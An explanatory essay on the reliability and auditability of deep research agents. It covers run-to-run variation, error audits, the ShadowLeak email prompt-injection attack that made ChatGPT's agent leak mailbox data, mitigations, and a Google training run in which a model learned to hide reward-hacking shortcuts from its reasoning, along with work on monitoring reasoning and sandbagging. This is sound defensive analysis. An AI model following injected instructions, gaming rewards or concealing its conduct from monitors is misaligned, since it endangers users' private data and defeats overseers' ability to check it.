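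### The same question ten times

An audit that runs each question once tests only one of the many reports the agent might have written. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains why identical requests lead to different runs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software often picks among them at random. One different word in a search query can bring back different pages and so change every later step. Changes to live web pages and the way a company's servers group requests add more variation.

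In April 2026, Pykälä and Kaski gave Google's newly released Deep Research agent the same open-ended cybersecurity prompt ten times (*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, 2026). They compared the reports in pairs using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two reports share divided by the total number of distinct items across the two. The median similarity was 0.12 for named entities, such as companies and hacking groups, and just over 0.01 for citations.

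A typical report named 162 entities and cited 79 web addresses. Two typical reports would share about 35 entities but only one or two addresses. The agent named many of the same countries and hacking groups each time, but almost entirely different security products and techniques. For most types of entity, it showed no sign of running out of new names by the tenth report.

Some of this variation is harmless, because hundreds of pages may support the same fact and a broad prompt leaves room for many reasonable selections. But a user who reruns a question to check a citation will probably not see that citation again, and someone who reads one report can't assume that it covers the main products or techniques. Pykälä and Kaski tested only one prompt and did not check whether the claims were true.

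Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, tried to find out where the variation starts. They used a ReAct agent based on Tongyi's, with a general-purpose Qwen model, and a search service designed to return the same results for the same query. The agent ran each of 20 questions ten times. For two reports with n₁ and n₂ findings or citations, the measure of variation is

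variation = 1 − shared / √(n₁ × n₂)

averaged over all pairs of runs. Two reports with 9 and 16 citations, 6 of them shared, have a variation of 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. Their Jaccard similarity would be 6/19, or 0.32, so the two studies' numbers are not directly comparable. For answers, the measure is simply the chance that two runs give different ones.

The researchers allowed randomness in only one part of the agent at a time, either writing queries, summarising pages, or drawing conclusions. Drawing conclusions caused the most variation. Randomness in the first step of a run also changed the final report much more than the same amount in the third. At the lower of two settings, the variation in findings averaged about 0.82 for randomness in the first step and 0.60 for the third.

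Across all settings, findings varied more (0.76) than citations (0.44), the reverse of the pattern with Google's agent. The steady search service probably explains much of the difference. Zhai's agent also cited only six or seven pages per report, so its citations had less room to vary. In this experiment, the agent often drew different findings from similar sources, which a reader could not detect from a log of the pages it opened.

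*TaxoBench* (2026) tests how well models organise research literature. When 12 models received the same material three times, their scores on one measure had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 points. Scores varied more when agents did their own searching, though the general ranking held. But the content can change between runs even when the score stays steady. In Zhan and colleagues' test, two runs differed in correctness on at most three of 50 questions, partly because most agents were usually wrong both times.

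Cost discourages this kind of testing. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes running ordinary agents 64 times per question, but OpenAI's o4-mini deep research model only eight times.

### Does a 1% error rate ruin a long run?

Early errors are a particular worry because agents take many steps. Suppose every step must succeed, each succeeds independently with probability p, and nothing can undo a failure. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time.

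Research seldom meets those conditions. A useless search costs money but does not spoil the answer if the next one works. An agent can also repair its mistakes. If it repairs 80% of them before they affect the answer, the harmful error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

Errors also cluster on certain questions. Suppose the agent never errs on the easy half of the questions and errs at 2% of steps on the hard half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent now succeeds on 57% of questions, including all the easy ones and 13% of the hard ones. The overall success rate would poorly predict performance on either group.

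Zhan and colleagues' audit suggests that most errors do not spread into later plans. Between 10% and 15% of claims were fabrications, but fewer than 2% of planned actions built on an earlier error. In the Gemini and OpenAI products, more than 57% of the errors that did spread came from the first third of the run. This agrees with Zhai's result about early randomness, so checking the first few searches may be more useful than checking just before the report.

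David Zhang's script cannot go back to correct a bad first query, and a model-run loop does so only if the model detects the problem.

Even the best current models leave faults in their finished work. In October, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November follow-up, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees. The results do not show how many errors the models caught and fixed as they worked.

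Epoch's test is small, and its tasks are broader than web research. But it covers models from late 2026, while the citation audits cover products more than a year old.

### Scripted and trained agents in the same audit

The OPPO study is the only one of these audits that groups systems by type: commercial products, open models, and frameworks, which are scaffolds that can run on various models. It publishes a score for each stage instead of a count of errors. Its formula for 100 tasks is

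score = 100 × cos(errors / 100 × 90°)

so a score of 43.99 corresponds to 71 errors. Reversing the formula gives these counts:

| System, late 2025 | Type | Reasoning errors | Retrieval errors | Writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Product | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| OpenAI's o3 deep research | Product | 47 | 74 | 71 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Open model | 80 | 80 | 69 |
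| MiroThinker | Open model | 66 | 83 | 90 |
| OWL | Framework | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| OpenManus | Framework | 57 | 78 | 88 |

Tongyi and MiroThinker were trained for research, but they made about as many errors as the two frameworks. OpenAI's trained product made more than twice as many errors as Google's. Google's lower count may be partly due to the grading, since a Gemini model classified the failures. The frameworks are not strictly scripted, and the systems in the study do not all use the same base model.

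No audit has run the same base model as both a script and a loop and checked the resulting claims, so there is no good evidence that either type is more reliable when the model is the same. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared finished products that differed in both model and scaffold. Zhan and colleagues report that the failure patterns persisted when they switched to a stronger model, which suggests that the scaffold matters, but they did not compare a script with a loop.

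There is better evidence that particular rules help. *FINDER* (2026), unrelated to OPPO's benchmark, kept the weights of four models fixed and gave each written lessons about the stage where it usually failed. Accuracy rose by 3.7 to 19.2 points. General advice also raised accuracy but did not reliably fix each model's specific weakness. The method needs a set of questions with known answers, and a single model classified the failures.

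Zhai and colleagues tested rules enforced partly by code, using a larger Qwen model on 20 questions from DeepSearchQA. The agent had to write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format. In the early steps, code also collected several sets of proposed queries and kept only those that appeared in every set. Average variation across answers, findings and citations fell from 0.69 to 0.47. The paper reports this as a 22% reduction, but a drop of 0.22 from 0.69 is a reduction of about a third. Accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. The fixed formats alone achieved the same accuracy, so adding the query rule made the agent more consistent but no more accurate.

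More consistent runs can also repeat the same mistake. With all the rules in place, two runs gave the same answer 62% of the time. Only 36% of answers were correct, so both runs can have given the same correct answer at most 36% of the time. They therefore gave the same wrong answer in at least 26% of pairs, compared with at least 14% before the rules. A user who ran the agent twice and trusted matching answers would have accepted those errors.

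## ShadowLeak: learned caution and rules enforced in software

The errors in these audits were accidental, but an attacker can also cause errors by hiding a prompt injection in text that the agent will read. In 2025, the security company Radware used one to make ChatGPT's deep research agent send private data from a mailbox to an outside server.

### A leak the customer could not see

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on a user who has connected Gmail to deep research and turned on web search. The attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks for research on their inbox, the agent reads the malicious email along with the rest and sends an employee's name and address to the attacker's server. The user doesn't have to click on anything and sees no sign of the transfer. This was a proof of concept, and Radware mentions no real victims.

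Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes such reports to companies, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. The researchers disclosed the flaw publicly on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

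Companies usually look for leaks in the traffic that leaves their own computers. They may filter web requests, monitor laptops or restrict what browsers can open. None of these measures could detect ShadowLeak, because the agent's browser ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data straight from there to the attacker. Earlier attacks had relied on the user's device to display something, such as an image, which gave the customer a chance to notice or block the request.

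Only OpenAI could have logged what its agent sent. Business customers can now retrieve records of deep research activity, but OpenAI's help page does not specify whether these include every web address the agent requested.

Radware reports that the final version of its email worked every time, but doesn't say how many times it tried. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints part of the email and gives a success rate of 50%. Radware wrote several versions, so the two companies may not have tested the same one. Both rates are far higher than those OpenAI published in February 2025.

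### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI's system card for deep research described two harms that a prompt injection could cause, a wrong answer and a leak of private data. It also described two kinds of safeguard. One was learned: OpenAI trained the model on new safety data to make it less likely to follow instructions it found online. The other was enforced by software, which limited what the agent could do regardless of what the model decided. For example, the agent could not build arbitrary web addresses, and its Python tool was offline. The rule about addresses matters because an address can carry data, which the website that receives the request can record.

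OpenAI tested the model before and after it added the safeguards. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Aim of the attack | Text only, before | Text only, after | With images, before | With images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent answer "hacked" | 4.04% | 0% | 9.38% | 0% |
| Make it answer "access granted" | 3.13% | 0% | 10.71% | 0% |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.50% | 0.51% | 18.52% | 2.63% |
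| Recommend or advertise a website | 3.05% | 0% | 5.41% | 0% |
| Do an irrelevant translation | 1.51% | 0% | 13.51% | 0% |

Across all the text-only tests, 30 of 986 attacks succeeded before the safety training and 1 of 985 afterwards. The tests with images used only 27 to 39 samples each, so their success rates are less certain.

Even so, a measured success rate of zero does not guarantee that an attack never works. If an attack worked 1.5% of the time, all 197 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time (0.985¹⁹⁷ ≈ 0.05). A low rate can also be enough for an attacker who sends the same email to many people. At 0.5%, an attack on 1,000 users would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent.

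The choice of attacks is a more serious limitation. All five were designed to change the agent's answer, not to make it leak information. The test set was also fixed, whereas an attacker can keep revising. Radware's researchers failed at first and changed their email until it worked reliably. The average success rate of a set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well the best possible attack would work. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that some real attacks would be more advanced than its tests and that some risk remained.

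OpenAI's later tests did include leaks. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July while Radware was still waiting for a fix, covers a successor that combined deep research with a visual browser. The model resisted 99.5% of attacks in a set of synthetic text examples. In the visual browser, on scenarios based on OpenAI's attempts to break the system, it resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, but only 67% of those that required it to fetch the data first. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent running on o3, did slightly better on both leak tests, with 80% and 75%.

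These figures describe the model without the product's other protections, which included automated monitors and requests for user confirmation. OpenAI also disabled ChatGPT's memory for this agent at launch so that an injection could not extract anything from it.

### The address rule after Gmail

When deep research launched, it could read the open web and any files the user uploaded, so an attacker could steal only what the user had put into the conversation. Connecting Gmail let the agent read the user's whole mailbox, and anyone who knew the user's address could add text to that mailbox by sending an email.

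The rule against arbitrary web addresses should have prevented ShadowLeak. But Radware observed no restriction on which addresses the agent could open directly, apart from some safeguards that worked inconsistently. A strict rule in ordinary code would give the same result every time, so these safeguards were probably the model's own caution or an automated filter. The rule may never have covered this use of the browser, or OpenAI may have relaxed it. OpenAI's later posts on the subject do not explain the discrepancy. The Python tool's lack of internet access did not prevent the leak, because the data left through the browser.

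Private data could also leak without an attack. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT could use information from connected apps when writing web searches. A search about a confidential project could therefore reveal details of it to the search provider. Research runs often last more than ten minutes, and no one approves the individual queries.

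OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around that rule too. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published the finding on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) set out a different rule, under which the agent can open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already added it to an index of public addresses. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has indexed is unlikely to contain one user's private data. If an address is not in the index, the software has the agent try another site or shows the user a warning. By March, this protection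 covered both searches and page visits in deep research.

OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites, but a link on a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one. Strict lists would also produce frequent false alarms, which users might learn to click through.

The new rule is meant to stop the agent from quietly leaking data through a URL. It does not make web pages trustworthy or stop an injection from distorting a report. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls it a significant improvement but not a solution, because small leaks are still possible. It also warns that some OpenAI developers might not use the protection because they don't know about it. OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps had lacked an earlier version of the protection.

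### Hard rules belong in code

These repairs support Josh Tobin's advice on Sequoia Capital's podcast to put hard rules in human-written code. Code can rule out a forbidden action that training can only make rare. ShadowLeak shows that this works only if the code covers every route to the forbidden result.

Restricting the agent's sources is a simpler example. At OpenAI's forum in March 2025, someone from NASA's Ames Research Center asked whether ChatGPT could search only Google Scholar and read at least 20 pages of results per query. The developers said the model would try to keep to the requested sources but "won't always do that". They added that they would love to support such requests in future.

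Eleven months later, OpenAI added a setting that restricts web searches to sites the user lists, provided full-web search is off. When full-web search is on, the agent favors the listed sites but can still search elsewhere. A user who wants only Google Scholar therefore needs to list it and leave full-web search off. The help page describes no setting for a minimum number of pages, so whether the agent reads at least 20, as requested, still depends on the model.

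Deep research also uses only the read functions of connected apps, so an injection can't make it send or delete emails through Gmail. This restriction alone would not have stopped ShadowLeak, which only needed the agent to read the mailbox and open a web address.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can provide reliable security. They propose limiting the agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action, even if the model follows an injected instruction.

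One of the paper's six patterns is plan-then-execute, in which the model chooses a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe. An injection hidden in a calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the software carries out only what is in the plan.

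If deep research had worked this way when Radware tested it, with a plan to read today's emails and then write a summary, no email could have made the agent open a web page. But if the plan had also included opening pages mentioned in the emails, the attacker could have supplied the address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that although a fixed plan controls which tools run and in what order, untrusted text can still affect the tools' inputs.

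How much flexibility an agent loses depends on the task. The researchers expect an email assistant to lose little, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer check whether the results are sufficient. Web research is closer to the database case. In the EMNLP question, Ellie Pavlick's name comes from a web page, which is untrusted text, and the most useful next search depends on that name.

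Another pattern recovers some of the flexibility by using two models. A planning model has the tools but never reads untrusted text, and a reading model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reading model's answers under labels. The planning model could then request a search for papers by "the author found in step 2" without receiving Pavlick's name. But its plan would have to specify in advance that step 2 produces an author, and it could not detect an obviously wrong name. The injection could still corrupt the reading model's answer.

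OpenAI's developer guide to its deep research models, since withdrawn, recommends a simpler separation for sensitive data. The developer first runs the research on the public web, then starts a second run that can read the private data but has no web access. This would have prevented ShadowLeak, because the agent would have had no browser while reading the mailbox. But it also prevents the agent from searching the web for something it finds in the private files, and such searches may be the whole reason for connecting them. The guide also advises developers to log and review tool calls, because "no automated filter can catch every case".

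### Where vendors and researchers stand in 2026

OpenAI does not expect training to solve the problem soon. In December 2025, The Decoder reported that the company called deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging" and expected the work to take years. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so software caps the refunds. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the trained model refuses, and that the address check is meant to stop the rest.

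Anthropic is more confident, at least about its coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default on most plans. In this mode, an automated classifier decides whether to allow the agent's actions. Willison reports that in tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted attacks, based on 72 scenarios, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. A separate study suggests that asking a person to confirm each action is also a weak safeguard. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands.

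Some evidence also comes from attackers who could adapt. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to extract a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but would still not use an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code in auto mode with Opus 5, which he says works 80% of the time. The model ran a harmful program without recognising it as harmful. It did not follow malicious instructions, as it would in a classic prompt injection, so a test limited to injections could have missed the attack. Rehberger recommends running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

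Anthropic has also had to tighten the rules it enforces in software. Claude's page-fetching tool could open addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, as well as links in pages it had already fetched. After a researcher, Ayush Paul, used those links to extract personal details, Anthropic stopped the tool from following them.

For people at high risk, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. The mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) lists deep research among the features the mode limits or turns off, and explains that OpenAI disables some features entirely when it can't give strong guarantees about data safety.

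Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of Lockdown Mode because its limits do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. Willison thinks a leak requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and that the last is the easiest to remove without making the system much less useful. Willison also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, says that Lockdown Mode is not meant for everyone, but that people at higher risk should find it worthwhile despite the lost functionality.

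## Google's 2026 training accident: whether written reasoning can be trusted

Software limits such as Lockdown Mode restrict what an agent can do, but they don't show why it acted as it did. When a model chooses its own steps, the main record of its reasons is its chain of thought. In October 2026, Google described a case in which training had accidentally made that record less complete.

The case involved reward hacking, earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

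The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes them from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

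If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start the totals would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

An auditor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the model's written reasoning would have seen a drop of about 10%, although the total had risen by a quarter and the number of unmentioned shortcuts had quadrupled. Searching for suspicious words would have been even more misleading. Adjusting the count by the unmentioned share from the start of training would not have fixed the problem. An auditor who found 80 mentioned shortcuts and assumed that 11.2% of the total were still unmentioned would have estimated 80 / 0.888 ≈ 90 shortcuts, far below the actual 126.

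### Why the penalty hid the shortcuts

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by no longer taking shortcuts, or by taking them without writing about them. The second is often easier, and it lets the model keep the reward that the shortcuts earn.

Google's published figures don't include the size of the penalty, but the GRPO formula used for DR Tulu shows how this can work. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a difficult programming task and gets a reward of 1 for each attempt that passes the tests. Four attempts take no shortcut and fail. The other four pass by taking a shortcut, which the reasoning mentions in three of them but not in the fourth.

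| Type of attempt | Number | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 1 for mentioning the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails | 4 | −1.00 | −0.38 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 3 | +1.00 | −0.38 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +1.00 | +2.65 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces open and silent shortcuts equally. Adding the penalty leaves only the silent shortcut with a reward, so training strongly reinforces that attempt and discourages the other seven, including the honest ones. If the penalty had instead depended on the code and had caught every shortcut, all eight attempts would have scored zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

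Google also looked at a comparable run after "thought visibility was removed", which presumably means that the grader could no longer read the reasoning. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the start. This makes it more likely that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the model's silence about hacking.

Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same mistake would be easy to make when training a research agent, although this run is not evidence that Google's research agents conceal anything. Suppose a grader meant to penalise unsupported claims can read the agent's reasoning as well as its report. An agent that writes "I can't find a source for this figure, so I'll estimate it" would lose marks, while one that makes the same estimate without comment might not. OpenAI does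 not specify in its system card whether deep research's grader could read the reasoning.

A related concern is how well a model can control its reasoning text. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google used to build its April research agents, can do this better than any current model. Nobody noticed at its release because CoTControl, the benchmark for this ability, did not yet exist. This ability removes one reason to assume that the reasoning is a spontaneous record, though it is not evidence that the model is hiding anything.

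### Three records of one run

An auditor can have up to three records of a run: the tool calls, which show what the agent did; the written reasoning, which gives the model's stated reasons; and the report the user receives.

Suppose the report on the EMNLP question names the right paper and states that all four authors' affiliations match, and the agent's reasoning includes the sentence "I checked the first page of the paper." If the log shows that the agent opened only a list of titles, the reasoning misdescribes the run even though the answer is correct. Comparing the reasoning with the tool calls would reveal this, but checking the report against its sources, as the citation audits did, would not.

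Such errors do occur, as when deep research's chain of thought mentioned tools the model did not have. OpenAI gives no figure in the system card for how often this happened.

Users of the original product had a further problem, because the reasoning they saw was a summary by o3-mini. If the summary mentioned a database that the agent had never searched, users could not tell whether the research model had invented the search or o3-mini had misread the research model's reasoning. OpenAI tested o3-mini's summaries for disallowed content and other safety problems, but the system card reports no test of their accuracy.

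### What the interfaces provide

Outsiders can get more of these records from some products than from others. Someone who runs an open model such as Tongyi's or DR Tulu in an open scaffold can save every prompt, tool call, result and line of reasoning. An open scaffold that calls a company's model over the internet can log everything it sends and receives, but not reasoning that the company withholds.

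OpenAI's programming interface for deep research gave developers more detail about how a report was produced than ChatGPT gave its users. In an introduction published in June 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised developers "all intermediate steps", including search queries, code with its output, and summaries of the reasoning. The interface also gave each citation's exact position in the report. OpenAI said this process was "abstracted away" in ChatGPT.

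The log described in OpenAI's developer guide recorded searching, opening a page and looking for text within a page as separate actions, so an auditor could tell whether the agent had opened a page or only seen it in search results. It also covered calls to the developer's own files and to outside tools. According to the guide, the mode recommended for long runs keeps a run's data for roughly ten minutes so that the developer's program can collect it. An audit months later would require a saved copy.

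These details describe the two specialised models that OpenAI shut down in July 2026. The guide says their output used the same format as OpenAI's other models, so a developer who switched to a general-purpose model probably still gets a similar log.

Google's interface appears to provide less. In the November 2026 version of its developer guide, Google lists steps of the agent's reasoning, parts of the report, and images as the content of the live feed, but not tool calls. Google requires developers to let it store every run. A stored run consists of a series of steps, but the guide's sample programs read only the report and images from it.

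| | Tool calls | Reasoning | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model in an open scaffold | All calls and results | Full text | Full text, and copies of the pages if the scaffold saves them |
| OpenAI's deep research models for developers, until July 2026 | Searches, page openings, code and other calls | Summaries | Full text, with the position of each citation |
| Google's agent for developers, November 2026 | Not listed in the live feed | Summaries, if turned on | Full text, with citations |

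The missing tool calls matter more than the shortened reasoning. With OpenAI's log, a developer could check a summary that mentions a search against the list of searches. A developer who has only Google's summaries and citations can check whether a cited page exists and supports the report, but has little to check the summary against.

Even OpenAI's log came from the company being audited. A customer could not confirm that it was complete, and in the ShadowLeak attack the stolen data never passed through the customer's network.

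A user might ask the agent why it chose a source. Google lets developers ask follow-up questions about a finished report, but in the guide's current example, the agent released in April does the research and Gemini 4 Argon answers the questions. In May, the same example used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model underneath the agent. A developer who copies the current example may therefore get an explanation from a model that took no part in the research. Its answer can be a useful guide to the report, but it is a reconstruction of the agent's reasons.

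### How much a reader of the reasoning can catch

A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. At the end of Google's accidental run, the model still mentioned almost 64% of its shortcuts, and an auditor who ignored the reasoning would have missed that evidence.

OpenAI has tested this more broadly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another model, to predict something of interest about an agent's behaviour. Its 13 evaluations use three methods:

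- The researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- The researchers choose a property they can measure in the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

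The main measure is called g-mean². In its basic form, it is

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it clears none of the honest runs.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI concluded that most leading models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". The worst result was on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect a model adjusting its answer to please the user, where monitorability was very low. This matters for research agents because, as the *DeepTRACE* audit found, research products often give one-sided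 answers to loaded questions. An auditor checking whether an agent had slanted a report to suit the user might find little evidence of it in the reasoning.

This kind of monitoring doesn't require a model to report every step. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any reader who knows that fact can still follow the reasoning. An omission is a problem only when the reader can't fill it in, as when an agent drops a source without giving a reason.

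Reinforcement learning could make reasoning less informative even without an accident like Google's. A length limit encourages shorter reasoning, and a model may earn more reward by avoiding lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards. OpenAI tracked two of its large training runs and found no meaningful decline in how informative the reasoning was, but it warns that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs could be different.

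In one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the monitor's score did fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging by then. Most of the remaining "cases" were ordinary wrong answers that looked like sandbagging by chance, so there was nothing in the reasoning for the monitor to find. With a stricter filter, too few real cases remained after about step 600 to report a score. A falling score can therefore mean either that a model has started to hide its behaviour or that it has stopped misbehaving, and someone has to read the runs to tell which.

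The evaluations can also detect the kind of damage Google described, at least in simple cases. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that the evaluations identified small test models that researchers had deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning. A developer who ran such tests throughout training might notice a misplaced penalty before the model reached users.

OpenAI says it already monitors reasoning to detect reward hacking in its leading models and in agents it uses internally. Its monitors have access to the full chain of thought, while users of its research products have had only summaries. An outside auditor working from summaries probably catches more than one who sees only actions and answers, but less than OpenAI does. OpenAI's post includes no test of monitoring from summaries, and nobody has published how much less such an auditor would catch.

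OpenAI also tried asking the model follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" These helped the monitor, particularly when the model had done little reasoning the first time. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The monitor improved less when it saw only the answer, and OpenAI concluded that models are "not forthcoming in their answers to the user". This is another reason to be careful with an agent's explanation of its own report, since users can normally read only the answer.

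### Testing a source's influence

A scripted workflow doesn't show why the model made its choices. The log of David Zhang's program shows that the model received a set of search results and returned up to three findings. The code sets the order of the steps, so we know why this one came after the search and before the report. But the log doesn't show why the model used one page and ignored another unless the model also wrote out its reasoning. That reasoning has the same weaknesses as an agent's.

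A script does make it easier to test an explanation. Each model call has a recorded input and a narrow job, so an auditor can remove one page from the input, run the step again and compare the results. This is the same idea as OpenAI's tests that change something in the task. Because models vary from run to run, the auditor has to repeat both versions. OpenAI uses 30 samples of each and calculates

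effect = rate with the change − rate without it

Suppose a finding appears in 24 of 30 runs when the page is included and 9 of 30 when it is missing. The effect is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.11. The effect is therefore about 4.5 standard errors, well above the threshold of 1.96 that Guan and colleagues use, so the page almost certainly influenced the result. If the finding appeared in 12 runs with the page and 9 without it, the effect would be 0.10 with a standard error of 0.12, which could easily be chance.

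The test measures a page's influence without relying on anything the model wrote about itself, but it can't show why the page was persuasive. It is also harder to use on a model-run loop, because removing a page early in a run may change every later search, leaving the auditor to compare two different investigations. With an open agent and a stored collection of pages, such as the one Ai2 built for DR Tulu 2, the test is expensive but possible. Customers of a closed product generally can't remove one page from the middle of a run.

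### What developers disclose and what the law requires

Much of the best evidence about written reasoning comes from voluntary disclosures by the companies that can read it. Google published figures from a training mistake that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on its models' reasoning. It has said it will report how well its future leading reasoning models can be monitored through their reasoning, as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It has also released most of the test data so that other developers can report comparable results.

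OpenAI has added results to the system cards of several older models, including o3 and GPT-5.2, both of which have powered deep research. The results apply to those models in general, and many of the tests use mathematics, coding and health questions, so the results may not predict how informative a model's reasoning would be after an hour of web research.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes logging duties mainly on systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The classification depends largely on a system's purpose. Searching the web and writing a cited report is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a deep research agent that compiles a market analysis would normally fall outside these duties.

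The same agent could fall within them if a company used it for a listed purpose, such as evaluating job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles individuals, as an agent researching a job applicant probably would. The start date for the duties depends on timetable changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

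The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require developers to document the model but not to log each run for customers. Even for high-risk systems, the logging provisions cover events, such as a search or a page opening, and do not mention a model's chain of thought. A company that used an agent to research job applicants could therefore be required to keep the agent's logs but have no record of why it trusted one web page about an applicant over another.
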